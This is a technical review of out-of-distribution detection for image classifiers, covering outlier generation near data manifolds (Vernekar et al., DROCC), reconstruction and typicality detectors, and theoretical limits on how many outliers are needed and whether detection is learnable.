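Suppose one class on the bent sheet has codes centred at (0, 0), with standard deviations of 1 for z₁ and 0.5 for z₂ and no correlation. The Mahalanobis distance is √(z₁² + 4z₂²), so the training point at (0.75, 0.5) has a distance of 1.25. In two dimensions, 95% of a Gaussian lies within r = 2.45, so the ellipsoid is the ellipse z₁² + 4z₂² = 6. The code (1.47, 0.98) is on this ellipse and decodes to the outlier (1.47, 0.98, 1.08), on the sheet, far up one side of the trough.

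But 5% of the training data lie outside the ellipse. A training example with the code (1.6, 1.07) has a distance of 2.67. It lies in almost the same direction as the outlier and farther out, yet it keeps its ordinary class label.

### What the settings do to an image

With β = 1, the changes to an image's 784 pixels have a total length of 1, so the root-mean-square change per pixel is 1/√784, or about 0.04 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). That is roughly 9 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. With β = 0.1, the root-mean-square change is less than one grey level, and saving the image in the usual format would round many of the pixels back to their original values.

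These images count as outliers only because MNIST's backgrounds are plain black, which makes even faint speckle unusual. Sensor noise in photographs could easily be that strong, and a classifier trained to reject such noise would reject ordinary photographs.

Computing the Jacobian's null space also makes very little difference here. On average, a random vector in pixel space has only 8/784, or about 1%, of its squared length along the surface, so adding random noise of the same length would give almost the same outliers. The calculation matters more when there are few normal directions, as on the bent sheet, where a random vector has on average two thirds of its squared length along the sheet.

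Vernekar and colleagues observe that the off-manifold outliers differ from the originals mostly in the background, while the on-manifold outliers differ mostly in the digit. They explain the background changes by saying that the data vary least in the normal directions. That is partly right, but most of a digit image is background, so even a random change to all the pixels falls mostly there.

Another complication is that the method adds v to the real image, not to its reconstruction. An eight-number code can't reproduce a digit exactly, so the real digit already lies some distance from the decoder's surface. If the reconstruction has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 per pixel, the digit is 2.8 units away from it, and adding a random normal vector of length 1 typically raises this to only about 3.0. Distance from the surface is therefore a poor way to tell these outliers from the originals,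 and the classifier can recognise them much more easily by their speckle.

The 95% threshold is the most doubtful choice in generating the on-manifold outliers. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 3,000 of them lie outside the ellipsoids whose surfaces supply the outliers. If the codes are Gaussian in eight dimensions, half of them lie beyond a distance of 2.7, and the ellipsoid is at 3.9. The outliers are therefore in a region where data are sparse but still present. An ellipsoid at 5.1 would enclose 99.9% of the codes and leave about 60 images outside, but the decoder was trained on fewer codes that far out, so its images there are less likely to be on the true manifold.

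One Gaussian per class is also a crude description of the codes. For example, people write 7 with and without a crossbar. If the codes for the two forms make separate clusters, a single ellipsoid encloses the gap between them, and the method generates no outliers there. The outliers also vary only in the eight directions that the decoder represents. If the true manifold has 14 dimensions, the method produces no on-manifold outliers beyond the edge of the data in the other six.

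Despite the conflicting labels, the classifiers' accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 98.9% on MNIST and from 91.9% to 91.2% on Fashion-MNIST. Vernekar's thesis likewise reports fewer confident mistakes on outliers with no loss of accuracy on the familiar classes. Accuracy may have held up partly because Vernekar and colleagues gave the reject class a weight of only 0.1 in the loss, so the ordinary label usually outweighs the reject label where the two conflict.

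Another possible explanation is that the classifier separates the two groups without learning where the data end. The in-distribution training images are all real, while the on-manifold outliers all come from a decoder, and variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry images. The classifier could therefore fit the training data by putting blurry digits in the reject class. To rule this out, one could decode codes from the middle of each ellipsoid and add the resulting images to the training set with their ordinary class labels. The classifier would then have to separate blurry images near the centre of a class from blurry images at its edge.

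### Two patches on a sphere

Vernekar and colleagues compared their outliers with the GAN's on a problem with few enough dimensions to plot. The two classes lie on the surface of a unit sphere, in diagonally opposite quadrants. This surface is the manifold, and the data have a boundary on it because each class covers only part of it.

The GAN left much of the boundary uncovered when it had no pre-trained classifier. The autoencoder's on-manifold outliers formed a closed ring around each patch. Its off-manifold outliers started from every training point, so they covered both sides of each patch, above and below the sphere's surface.

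This is good evidence that the GAN can miss large parts of even a simple boundary. It is weaker evidence for the autoencoder, because the task was easy. One Gaussian fits a compact patch well, and each point on a sphere has just two normal directions, outward and inward, so a few random steps cover both. On MNIST, the normal directions span 776 dimensions. Vernekar and colleagues concede that covering them would take a lot of computation, though they found that a few outliers were enough in practice. The comparison also relies on plots, with no measure of coverage and no results from a classifier trained on the sphere data.

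### Results on digits and clothing

The image experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the first five classes of each. The test outliers included handwritten letters from EMNIST and letters in many typefaces from NotMNIST. The table gives some of the FPR95 results in per cent. The ODIN detector rescales the class scores and slightly alters each input to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features are from those of the known classes.

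| Training data | Test outliers | Softmax | GAN with confidence loss | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Autoencoder with reject class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 28.0 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 31.2 | 1.6 |
| MNIST | NotMNIST (used for tuning) | 13.1 | 26.5 | 11.3 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 84.5 | 87.4 | 70.2 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST letters (used for tuning) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 83.5 | 10.1 | 6.4 |
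| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian noise | 99.1 | 32.2 | 4.5 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 20.4 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Digits 0–4 | EMNIST letters | 25.3 | 22.1 | 26.4 | 12.9 | 3.7 |
| Fashion classes 0–4 | Fashion classes 5–9 | 73.5 | 55.8 | 29.2 | 75.8 | 19.7 |

Most of the gains are large. An MNIST classifier trained with the GAN accepted 31.0% of the handwritten letters, and one trained with the autoencoder's outliers accepted 1.6%. The GAN is a weak baseline here, since plain softmax accepted 28.0%, but the improvement over softmax is also large.

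Vernekar and colleagues chose the range of β, the weight of the reject class and the learning rate partly by performance on one set of test outliers, NotMNIST for the digit classifiers and EMNIST letters for the clothing classifiers. The results on those sets are therefore optimistic, but the 1.6% isn't one of them. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector benefited more from this kind of tuning, because the researchers tuned them separately for every test set. But for their own method, the researchers tried two outlier scores, the probability of the reject class and the highest probability of any ordinary class, and reported whichever did better.

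As hoped, the clothing classifier trained on outliers near the data also rejected inputs farther away, at least when they were Gaussian noise. It rejected all the noise images, which are about 30 units from a training image, while the off-manifold outliers are at most 1 unit from one. This may not be surprising if the classifier has learned to detect speckle, since the noise images have far more of it.

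On the digits 5 to 9, the autoencoder's outliers gave no benefit. The FPR95 was 23.0%, against 21.9% for the GAN and 18.2% for plain softmax, which trained without outliers. These differences may be noise, since each test has only one figure, with no spread across training runs. The AUROCs are also nearly equal, at 93.8%, 92.9% and 94.2% in the same order.

The type of outlier is a plausible explanation. An off-manifold outlier made from a 4 is the same 4 with faint speckle, and an on-manifold outlier is an oddly written 4. Neither looks much like a 9. Even if a 9 counts as off the manifold of the 4s, random speckle almost never moves a 4 in the direction of a 9.

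It is unclear why the method does so well on letters, which are also handwritten shapes. The 1.6% is almost too good, because people often write the letter O exactly like a zero, and many I's and L's look like a 1. These three letters make up more than a tenth of the alphabet, so a detector that relied only on shape should accept many more letters.

However, the letters and the digits went through different image processing, including a blur for the letters. The classifier may be reacting to the texture of the strokes, which it would have learned to detect from its training outliers. The digits 5 to 9 come from the same collection as the training digits and were processed the same way, so texture does not distinguish them. This would explain both results, but no experiment in the paper tests it.

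The held-out clothing classes fit this explanation less well. They also went through the same processing as the training classes, yet the FPR95 fell from 73.5% with softmax to 19.7%. The classifier trained on T-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses and coats, and the held-out classes are sandals, shirts, trainers, bags and ankle boots. Only the shirts closely resemble the training classes. A detector that accepted every shirt and rejected the other four held-out classes would have an FPR95 of 20%, very close to the actual result, but the paper doesn't break the errors down by class.

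### Both kinds in one training set

Every autoencoder result in the table comes from a classifier trained on both off-manifold and on-manifold outliers, so the table doesn't show that a classifier needs both kinds. Either the speckled digits or the decoded ones may have produced nearly all the improvement.

Vernekar and colleagues claim a "substantial gain" from training with the on-manifold outliers and use that gain to defend their choice of a single Gaussian per class, but they report no figures for it. Even if they had, a gain from adding decoded images could come from the blur in those images.

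The comparison with the GAN leaves a similar doubt, because the two methods differ in the training target as well as the outliers. Vernekar and colleagues take their method's advantage as evidence that their outliers are more diverse and cover the boundary better, but the training target could also explain it. A direct test would train four classifiers, all with the reject class: one on each kind of outlier alone, one on both, and one on random speckle added without the Jacobian.

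### The same split without training outliers

Detectors that never train on outliers provide separate evidence for the distinction. A common one trains an autoencoder on familiar images and flags any input that it reconstructs badly. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, a 2018 paper by Denouden, Salay and colleagues at Waterloo, including Vernekar, reports that such autoencoders sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar images better than familiar ones. One autoencoder trained on zeros reconstructed some other digits with less error than it did about half of the test zeros.

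Their explanation is that these digits lie near the surface the autoencoder can reproduce, but far from the part the training data occupy. They are on-manifold outliers, at least relative to the learned manifold. Reconstruction error misses them because it measures roughly how far an input is from the surface. Making the code longer doesn't solve the problem, because a big enough autoencoder can learn to copy any input perfectly, including outliers.

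Denouden and colleagues therefore added the Mahalanobis distance between an input's code and the mean training code:

novelty(x) = a · D_M(E(x)) + b · ℓ(x, D(E(x)))

E is the encoder, D is the decoder, D_M is the Mahalanobis distance and ℓ is the reconstruction error. The weights a and b put the two terms on a common scale. Each is one divided by the standard deviation of its term on held-out familiar images, so setting them requires no outliers.

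In the square-patch example, reconstruction error is a point's distance from the plane, and latent distance is its distance from the centre of the patch, measured within the plane. Limiting only one of them leaves the accepted region unbounded, but limiting their sum bounds it in every direction, because neither term can exceed the limit.

The researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each MNIST digit and used the other nine digits as outliers. They tried ten code lengths, from 2 numbers to 798. The table gives the FPR95 in per cent, first at the code length where reconstruction error has its lowest FPR95, and then at the length where the combined score has its lowest.

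| Training digit | Reconstruction error, at its best length | Combined score, at the same length | Combined score, at its own best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 47.4 | 33.5 | 26.3 |
| 3 | 72.3 | 41.3 | 26.0 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 25.8 | 24.7 |
| 5 | 27.2 | 65.6 | 20.2 |
| 6 | 38.0 | 28.0 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 39.3 | 20.9 | 19.3 |
| 8 | 99.8 | 62.5 | 43.0 |
| 9 | 50.6 | 26.3 | 9.3 |

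At the same code length, the latent distance helps for eight of the ten digits. Reconstruction error does worst on the digit 8, where it accepts 99.8% of the outliers, perhaps because an autoencoder that can reconstruct the loops and crossings of an 8 can also reconstruct most other digits. An autoencoder trained on 1s can reconstruct little besides a single stroke, so reconstruction error is nearly perfect by itself for that digit, and the latent distance only adds noise.

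For the digit 5, adding the latent distance raised the FPR95 from 27.2% to 65.6% when the autoencoder's codes had only two numbers. With codes that short, many outliers probably land among the 5s, just as points high above the patch project into the middle of it. With 32 numbers, the combined score's FPR95 was 20.2%, lower than reconstruction error alone achieved at any code length. But someone without test outliers wouldn't know which length to choose, and the combined score also fails when the codes are very long. For the digit 2, its FPR95 was 26.3% with 16 numbers but 98.9% with 798.

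These results show that real unfamiliar images can be outliers in either sense, and that measuring both distances improves detection. They don't show that a classifier has to train on both kinds of outlier, because the researchers supplied the formula for the latent distance, so it didn't have to be learned from examples.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (2022), Osada, Takahashi and colleagues combined two similar measures on colour photographs. They used a normalizing flow, a network that turns an image into a latent vector with as many numbers as the image and can, in theory, turn it back exactly. In practice, rounding makes the reconstruction slightly wrong. Osada and colleagues argue that these errors grow for inputs off the data manifold, partly because the network has to stretch space very sharply there. A flow's reconstruction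 error can therefore also reveal off-manifold inputs.

Their other measure is typicality. Training makes the latent vectors of familiar images resemble draws from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and such draws nearly always have a length close to √d, which is about 55.4 for CIFAR-10. A vector of a very different length is atypical. The detector moves the latent vector z along its own direction before converting it back into an image, by an amount proportional to

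((‖z‖ − √d) / √d)².

The shift is close to zero for typical vectors and increases the reconstruction error for atypical ones. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for each measure and for the combination. The adversarial examples are images that the researchers altered slightly to make a classifier misclassify them.

| Training data | Test outliers | Reconstruction error | Typicality | Combination |
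|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | Faces | 46.7 | 97.5 | 95.6 |
| TinyImageNet | Bedrooms | 62.0 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| TinyImageNet | Adversarial examples (Carlini–Wagner attack) | 92.4 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| TinyImageNet | Average over ten sets | 79.9 | 88.7 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average over eleven sets | 94.9 | 79.5 | 96.3 |

With TinyImageNet as the training data, reconstruction error does no better than chance on faces and typicality barely detects the adversarial examples, but combining the two measures works well on both. On larger ImageNet photographs, reconstruction error alone works well enough that adding typicality makes little difference.

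This split differs slightly from the one between off-manifold and on-manifold outliers. A flow's latent space has as many dimensions as the pixel space, so the length of a latent vector doesn't measure position along a low-dimensional surface. The length also leaves out much of the information in the vector. For example, in five dimensions, the vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) has the typical length, although its first coordinate is unusually large. Osada and colleagues designed their detector for off-manifold inputs, and they expect it to have difficulty detecting an outlier that lies on the manifold and has a typical latent vector.

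## How many outliers it would take to cover the off-manifold boundary

Vernekar and colleagues make an off-manifold outlier by taking a random step from a digit into a 776-dimensional normal space. The boundary they want the classifier to learn surrounds the digit in all 776 dimensions, so after a few steps most of the boundary still has no outlier nearby. A theorem by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell gives a rough idea of how many more outliers are needed, although it concerns a different problem.

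### Balls around the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell studied adversarial examples. Adversarial training, a common defence, searches for the most harmful changes within a distance ε of each training point and trains the classifier to keep the original label on them. At best, this guarantees the right label inside a ball of radius ε around every training point. But the classifier should be right throughout the tube of all points within ε of the manifold, including the parts between training points. The theorem limits the share of the tube that the balls can fill.

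It assumes n training points on a k-dimensional manifold with a finite volume V, in a space of d dimensions. The radius ε must not exceed the distance from the manifold to its medial axis, the set of points that have two or more nearest points on the manifold. This stops the tube from running into itself. The share is then at most

π^(k/2) · [Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] · n · εᵏ / V,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions (Γ(m + 1) = m! for whole numbers m). If the codimension d − k grows while n, k, ε and V stay fixed, the bound falls towards zero.

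The balls can cover the tube only if their total volume is at least as large as the tube's. The total volume of n balls is at most n times the volume of one d-dimensional ball, and less if they overlap. At every point of the manifold, the tube contains a disc of radius ε that extends in all d − k normal directions, so the tube's volume is at least V times the disc's. Combining these two bounds gives the formula. The bound on the tube's volume holds for flat manifolds but can fail slightly for closed surfaces with many saddle-shaped regions, where the proof needs a small correction.

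In the flat case, if the training points form a regular grid just fine enough for the balls to cover the manifold, the radius and the size of the manifold cancel out of the formula. For an 8-dimensional manifold in a 784-dimensional space, as in Vernekar and colleagues' digit model, the balls fill at most 7 parts in 100 million of the tube. A classifier can therefore be right everywhere on the manifold with almost no guarantee about its predictions just off it.

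### Experiments with circles and planes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on two parallel square sheets, one per class, 20 units on a side and 2 units apart. They trained on 450 grid points, whose balls of radius 1 cover both sheets, and tested at the centres of the grid squares. For this arrangement, the bound is about 3.5/d of the tube in d dimensions, which is 35% in 10 dimensions and 0.7% in 500.

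Even after adversarial training with ε = 1, an attack easily found misclassified points less than 1 unit from the test points, and as the codimension grew, smaller changes to the test points were enough to cause errors. Training on 1,682 or 6,498 grid points helped, particularly in low codimension. But a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training point, made no errors with the original 450 points.

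In another experiment, the two classes were concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3. Networks trained in the ordinary way became steadily easier to fool as the codimension increased. The researchers also measured how closely the changes made by a standard gradient-based attack lined up with the normal directions. The table compares these measurements with the values expected for a random direction.

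| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In low codimension, the attacks clearly tend towards the normal directions. In codimension 100 or more, nearly every direction is close to normal, so the attacks' alignment with the normal directions is not evidence that the network is weaker in those directions than in others.

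### One outlier per direction

The theorem doesn't apply directly to training on outliers, because the points added in adversarial training keep their class label and together have to fill the tube, while training outliers get the reject label and have to cover the tube's outer edge.

Covering the off-manifold boundary takes far more points. The theorem's lower limit on the number of balls grows only as a power of the codimension, because a ball centred on a data point extends equally far in every direction. An outlier lies in only one direction from the data point, so the number needed grows exponentially with the codimension.

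Suppose outliers lie at a distance r from a data point, and a new point lies at the same distance in another direction. If the angle at the data point between the new point and an outlier is 60 degrees, the three points form an equilateral triangle. At any larger angle, the new point is closer to the data point than to the outlier. A reasonable minimum for coverage is therefore an outlier within 60 degrees of every direction.

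Each outlier accounts for a cap on the sphere of directions. In m dimensions, the cap's share of the sphere is

∫₀^60° sin^(m−2) θ dθ / ∫₀^180° sin^(m−2) θ dθ,

and the number of outliers must be at least one divided by this share. With m = 8, the cap is 8.5% of the sphere, and 1/0.085 is about 11.7, so at least 12 outliers are necessary. With m = 776, the share is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵⁰, which gives at least 9 × 10⁴⁹ outliers.

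The smaller number applies to on-manifold outliers. Vernekar and colleagues take these from one ellipsoid per class in the 8-dimensional latent space, and rescaling the axes turns each ellipsoid into a sphere. If each outlier covers the directions within 60 degrees of it, the minimum is 12 per class, or 120 for ten digits. Covering the whole sphere takes more because the covered regions overlap, but 112 outliers per class are enough. One such set consists of all the points with two non-zero coordinates of equal size, positive or negative, and six zeros. Random draws also work well. After 100 of them, the chance that a given direction has no outlier within 60 degrees is about 1 in 7,400.

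A single training image needs a minimum of about 10⁵⁰ off-manifold outliers, and MNIST has 60,000 training images. Images close to each other could share some outliers, but sharing can't help much when one image alone needs so many.

On-manifold coverage is feasible only because the latent space is small, but earlier estimates of the dimension of image data vary widely. The table repeats the count for several of these estimates.

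| Dimension | What it describes | Outliers needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Latent codes for digits in the Waterloo method | 12 |
| 20 | Huang and colleagues' higher estimate for a single digit | 96 |
| 34 | Their highest contrast-corrected estimate for CIFAR-10 birds and cats | about 900 |
| 152 | Highest diffusion-based estimate for a single digit | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 776 | Normal space in the Waterloo method | 9 × 10⁴⁹ |

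If a digit really varies in 152 ways, covering the on-manifold boundary is out of reach too.

### How a few outliers can be enough

Vernekar and colleagues report that a few outliers were enough in practice, which seems to conflict with these numbers. They don't say how many, and they tested the classifier only on fixed test sets, without searching for outliers that it wrongly accepts.

One of those test sets consists of random points on a sphere in pixel space whose radius is the distance from the origin to the farthest training image. The clothing classifier had an FPR95 of 0.6% on these images, compared with 97.2% for ordinary softmax. So the classifier learned to reject inputs in directions that none of its training outliers came close to.

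This result is only weak evidence that the classifier has learned where the data end, because the test images are so far away. Suppose 1,000 random off-manifold outliers surround one digit at a distance r. The outlier closest to a new random direction is typically about 83 degrees away from it, but a nearest-neighbour classifier would start rejecting points in that direction at about 4.3r. The training outliers are at most 1 unit from their originals, so rejection would start within about 4.3 units. A digit with 100 white pixels is 10 units from the origin, and the random test images are at least that far from the digit.

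The count of 10⁵⁰ applies only to a learner that infers nothing about the space between its training points. Real learning rules generalize to that space in some way. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in a k-dimensional version of their two sheets, a learner that is right only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as a nearest-neighbour classifier to be equally safe. With k = 8, that is at least 16 times as many.

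Nearest neighbour does well there because, for example, moving an input perpendicular to the plane of the two circles adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point, so the closest point stays the closest and the label doesn't change. This is right for class labels but can be wrong for outlier detection. If all the training outliers are on-manifold, nearest neighbour accepts every point in the infinite column above and below the square patch.

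A neural network can extrapolate more usefully. If 776 pixels are black in every training image, a network can add up the absolute changes to those pixels and reject any image whose total exceeds a threshold. A ReLU network can compute this total with two units per pixel, since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t). The threshold is a single number, so one outlier can be enough to set it, which closes the boundary in all 776 dimensions.

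But this boundary has the wrong shape. A random change of length 1 is spread thinly over the pixels, and its absolute values add up to about 22. If all the training outliers are of this kind, a threshold of 20 on that sum classifies them correctly. A network that learns this threshold rejects faint speckle but accepts a digit with 19 black pixels turned white, which is enough to draw a short extra stroke. That change has a length of 4.4, more than four times that of any training outlier.

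No one has shown that Vernekar and colleagues' classifier uses such a rule. But it would fit their results, since the classifier rejected noise very well but did no better than softmax on unseen digits, which differ from the training digits in their strokes. More random outliers would hardly help in this example, because a random vector in 776 dimensions almost never concentrates its length in a few pixels. An adversarial search avoids the need for so many outliers by looking directly for ones that the classifier accepts. Experiments are needed to tell how much adding more outliers helps in practice, and researchers have also run them with images from diffusion models.

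### Formal limits on detecting arbitrary outliers

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that in many settings no learning method extrapolates correctly for all possible outliers. The learner in the paper is trained only on in-distribution data. Detection counts as learnable if, as the sample grows, the learner's expected error approaches the lowest error possible for its type of classifier, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of in-distribution and outlier distributions.

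These results also cover methods that generate outliers from the training data, provided nobody tunes them on real outliers. Such a method may use its training data more effectively, but unlike collected outlier images, it adds no new information about what the test outliers will be.

Detection isn't learnable if every pair of distributions is permitted. One obstacle is overlap. If a handwritten O looks exactly like a zero, a detector trained on digits must either accept the O or reject the zero.

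Fang and colleagues show that even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap, detection is not learnable with classifiers that have a finite VC dimension, can accept infinitely many inputs, and can reject any given input. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a type of classifier can label in every possible way, and it is generally finite for neural networks of a fixed size. Without overlap, fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough.

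Digit images technically meet the finiteness condition, since 784 pixels with 256 grey levels allow about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. But the theorem gives no reason to expect success from a sample of practical size, and finiteness alone isn't enough when AUROC is the measure. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that detection isn't learnable under AUROC once the number of possible inputs reaches (28v + 14) log(14v + 7), where v is the VC dimension of the comparisons that the detector's scores can make between two inputs. This assumes that the detector could rank any single input as the most unusual. No network that anyone could build has a v large enough to raise this threshold above 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

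The results showing that out-of-distribution detection is learnable restrict the outliers. One applies when an equal mixture of in-distribution data and outliers has a density between fixed limits over a fixed region of finite size, and a class of limited capacity contains a perfect classifier. The upper limit on density stops the outliers from crowding into a tiny part of the space. These conditions roughly match a test on varied outliers that nobody chose to exploit the detector's gaps, where a small gap in the boundary does little harm. An attacker who puts every outlier in that gap violates the density assumption.

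Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if one sample size is enough for every permitted pair of distributions, and non-uniformly learnable if the required sample size may vary between pairs without an upper limit. The table gives their main results.

| Assumptions | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
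|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Yes | If the data fit within a known diameter |
| No overlap, and a limit on how abruptly the density of the data or of the outliers can change | Yes | If the data fit within a known diameter |
| No overlap, and the data fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex region, and data with a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

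The result in the first row is stronger than the earlier impossibility result because it applies to every type of classifier. If α is the share of outliers among the test inputs, no learner can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every case. When half the test inputs are outliers, this bound is 25%, while accepting every input gives an error of 50%. The proof uses rules that accept all but one point of an interval. Because these rules have a VC dimension of only 1, the result disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a perfect detector exists in a class with a finite VC dimension.

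For outliers beyond a known gap τ, Garov and Chaudhuri give a simple learner that accepts everything within τ of a training point. It never accepts an outlier, and it accepts more of the data as the sample grows. The region it accepts is a union of balls around the training points, as in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, so codimension matters here too if the data are noisy. A grid with 16 balls of radius 1 per unit of volume covers a flat 8-dimensional manifold. If noise spreads the data through a tube of radius 1 around that manifold in 784 dimensions, covering the tube takes at least 240 million such balls per unit of the manifold's volume.

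The limit on abrupt changes in density is more surprising, because it makes detection learnable even when outliers come arbitrarily close to the data. If it applies to the outliers, few of them can lie right next to the data. If it applies to the data, their density has to fade towards the edge, so a learner can discard the sparsest regions and lose little of the data. But data on a low-dimensional manifold have no density in the full space, and if they fill a thin tube around the manifold, their density has to rise very steeply. For images, the limit is therefore easier to justify for the outliers than for the data, but this again excludes an attacker who concentrates outliers at the edge.

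## Searching for the most damaging off-manifold points

An adversarial search avoids wasting outliers on directions where the classifier already rejects inputs. At each training step, the search looks near a training example for a point that the current classifier wrongly accepts, and the classifier learns to reject it. The next search has to find a different mistake, so a few outliers per step can correct errors in many directions.

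*DROCC* (deep robust one-class classification; Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) used this approach for anomaly detection with a single known class. The detector trains only on that class, such as photographs of deer, and has to reject everything else.

### The shell and the search

Goyal and colleagues assume that the known class lies on a low-dimensional manifold, that the manifold is nearly flat at small scales, and that the training examples sample it densely. If so, nearly every member of the class is close to some training example, and most points farther than a small radius r from every training example are outliers.

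For each training example xᵢ, the method considers points that are at most γr from xᵢ and at least r from every training example. It trains a network f with weights θ to minimise

λ‖θ‖² + Σᵢ [ℓ(f(xᵢ), 1) + μ · max ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), −1)],

where the maximum is over the permitted points x̃ᵢ. ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, with 1 as the label for familiar inputs and −1 for outliers. The constant μ sets the weight of the outliers, and λ penalises large network weights. For each training example, the maximum selects the outlier that the network gets most badly wrong.

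Checking a candidate's distance from every training example takes too much computation, so the algorithm checks only its distance from xᵢ. The permitted region becomes a shell around xᵢ, with inner radius r and outer radius γr. After some initial training on familiar data alone, each training step works as follows:

1. Add a random vector h to the training example x.
2. Find the direction in which changing h most increases the outlier loss, and move h a fixed distance that way. This makes the network more confident that x + h is familiar.
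3. If h is shorter than r, stretch it to length r. If it is longer than γr, shrink it to length γr.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then update the network's weights, with x labelled as familiar and x + h as an outlier.

For example, if r = 1 and γ = 2, step 3 shrinks the vector (3, 4), of length 5, to (1.2, 1.6), of length 2. For images, Goyal and colleagues set γ to 1, so the shell is a sphere and every outlier lies exactly r from its starting example.

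### Off the manifold or along it

The method does not confine the search to normal directions. Suppose training examples densely fill the square patch from the first section, with r = 0.1 and γ = 1. Under the original definition, an example in the middle of the patch has only two permitted outliers, one straight above it and one straight below, because any other point at that distance is too close to a neighbouring example. An example on the right-hand edge, at (1, 0, 0), has a half-circle of them, from (1, 0, 0.1) through (1.1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, −0.1). The definition therefore permits both off-manifold and on-manifold outliers, as well as points in the diagonal directions between them.

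Unlike the original definition, the simplified shell permits horizontal moves from the middle of the patch. These moves end among the training data, so ordinary data could get the outlier label. Goyal and colleagues report that the search did not find such points in practice, and they give the outlier loss a lower weight as a precaution.

In pixel space, the search is unlikely to move along the manifold. The random starting vector is almost perpendicular to it, and the search hardly changes the vector's direction. Goyal and colleagues list a step length of 0.001 for nine of the ten classes, and radii from 8 to 40, so even a thousand steps would move the point by at most 1 unit. The network is in effect training on random off-manifold outliers, each adjusted slightly to make the network more likely to accept it.

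DROCC's success on low-dimensional data can't show that on-manifold outliers are dispensable, because the shell supplies them too. In one test, the familiar data fill a solid ball of radius 1, so every outlier is on-manifold in training as well as in testing. On outliers 1.2 units from the centre, DROCC had an AUROC of 99.4%, compared with 93.3% for Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point. In another test, the familiar data lie on a wavy line in the plane, and the outliers lie on copies of it shifted up and down by 0.2. DROCC had an AUROC of 96.8% and Deep SVDD 65.9%. A simple nearest-neighbour detector scored 100% on both tests.

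For photographs, nearly all the training outliers are off-manifold, but the test doesn't require on-manifold ones. The test outliers for the deer detector are the other nine classes. If each class has its own manifold, a lorry is off the deer manifold. A detector could then get a perfect score by accepting the entire deer manifold and rejecting everything else, without learning where the deer data end. Testing the on-manifold boundary would require something like deer in poses outside the training range.

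### How much the search adds

Goyal and colleagues also trained a version of DROCC that omits the search and uses random points at the same distance. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for five of the CIFAR-10 classes and the average over all ten. The GEOM detector learns to identify the flip, shift or rotation applied to a familiar image, and treats an image as an anomaly when it can't identify the transformation.

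| Known class | Deep SVDD | DROCC, random points | DROCC, searched points | GEOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 61.7 | 79.7 | 81.7 | 74.7 |
| Cat | 59.1 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 72.4 |
| Deer | 60.9 | 56.1 | 73.6 | 87.8 |
| Horse | 67.3 | 62.1 | 71.4 | 95.5 |
| Ship | 75.9 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Average of ten | 64.8 | 69.3 | 74.2 | 86.0 |

The search adds about 5 points on average, mostly from the deer, dog and horse classes, and nothing for cats, frogs and ships. Goyal and colleagues say it helps because random sampling in many dimensions doesn't find points close enough to the manifold. That seems wrong for images, because with or without the search, the method puts every outlier at distance r from its example, in a direction almost perpendicular to the manifold. The search more likely helps because it finds points the network currently accepts.

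GEOM beats DROCC on nine of the ten classes. Goyal and colleagues object that GEOM depends on the familiar images being mostly upright. When they added flipped and slightly rotated copies to the data, GEOM's average fell to 69.1%, while DROCC's fell only to 71.6%. This supports their claim that DROCC needs less knowledge of the domain. But on the standard benchmark, training on nearby outliers is clearly not the best method.

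DROCC also needs a good radius, r. If r is too large, the detector accepts too much, and if it is too small, the network has trouble separating the outliers from the data. The best radius varies fivefold between CIFAR-10 classes, and it seems hard to find without examples of anomalies. *Universal Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (2024), which applied DROCC to particle collisions, used known signals during validation to stabilise the method and choose its settings.

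The radius r is harder to choose when the data are noisy in some directions. In a test with ten coordinates, Goyal and colleagues drew two from a wavy line and filled the other eight with noise. Because of the noise, r had to be raised to √10, or about 3.2, and the learned boundary no longer followed the line. The same radius applies in every direction, so noise in some directions loosens the boundary in the others.

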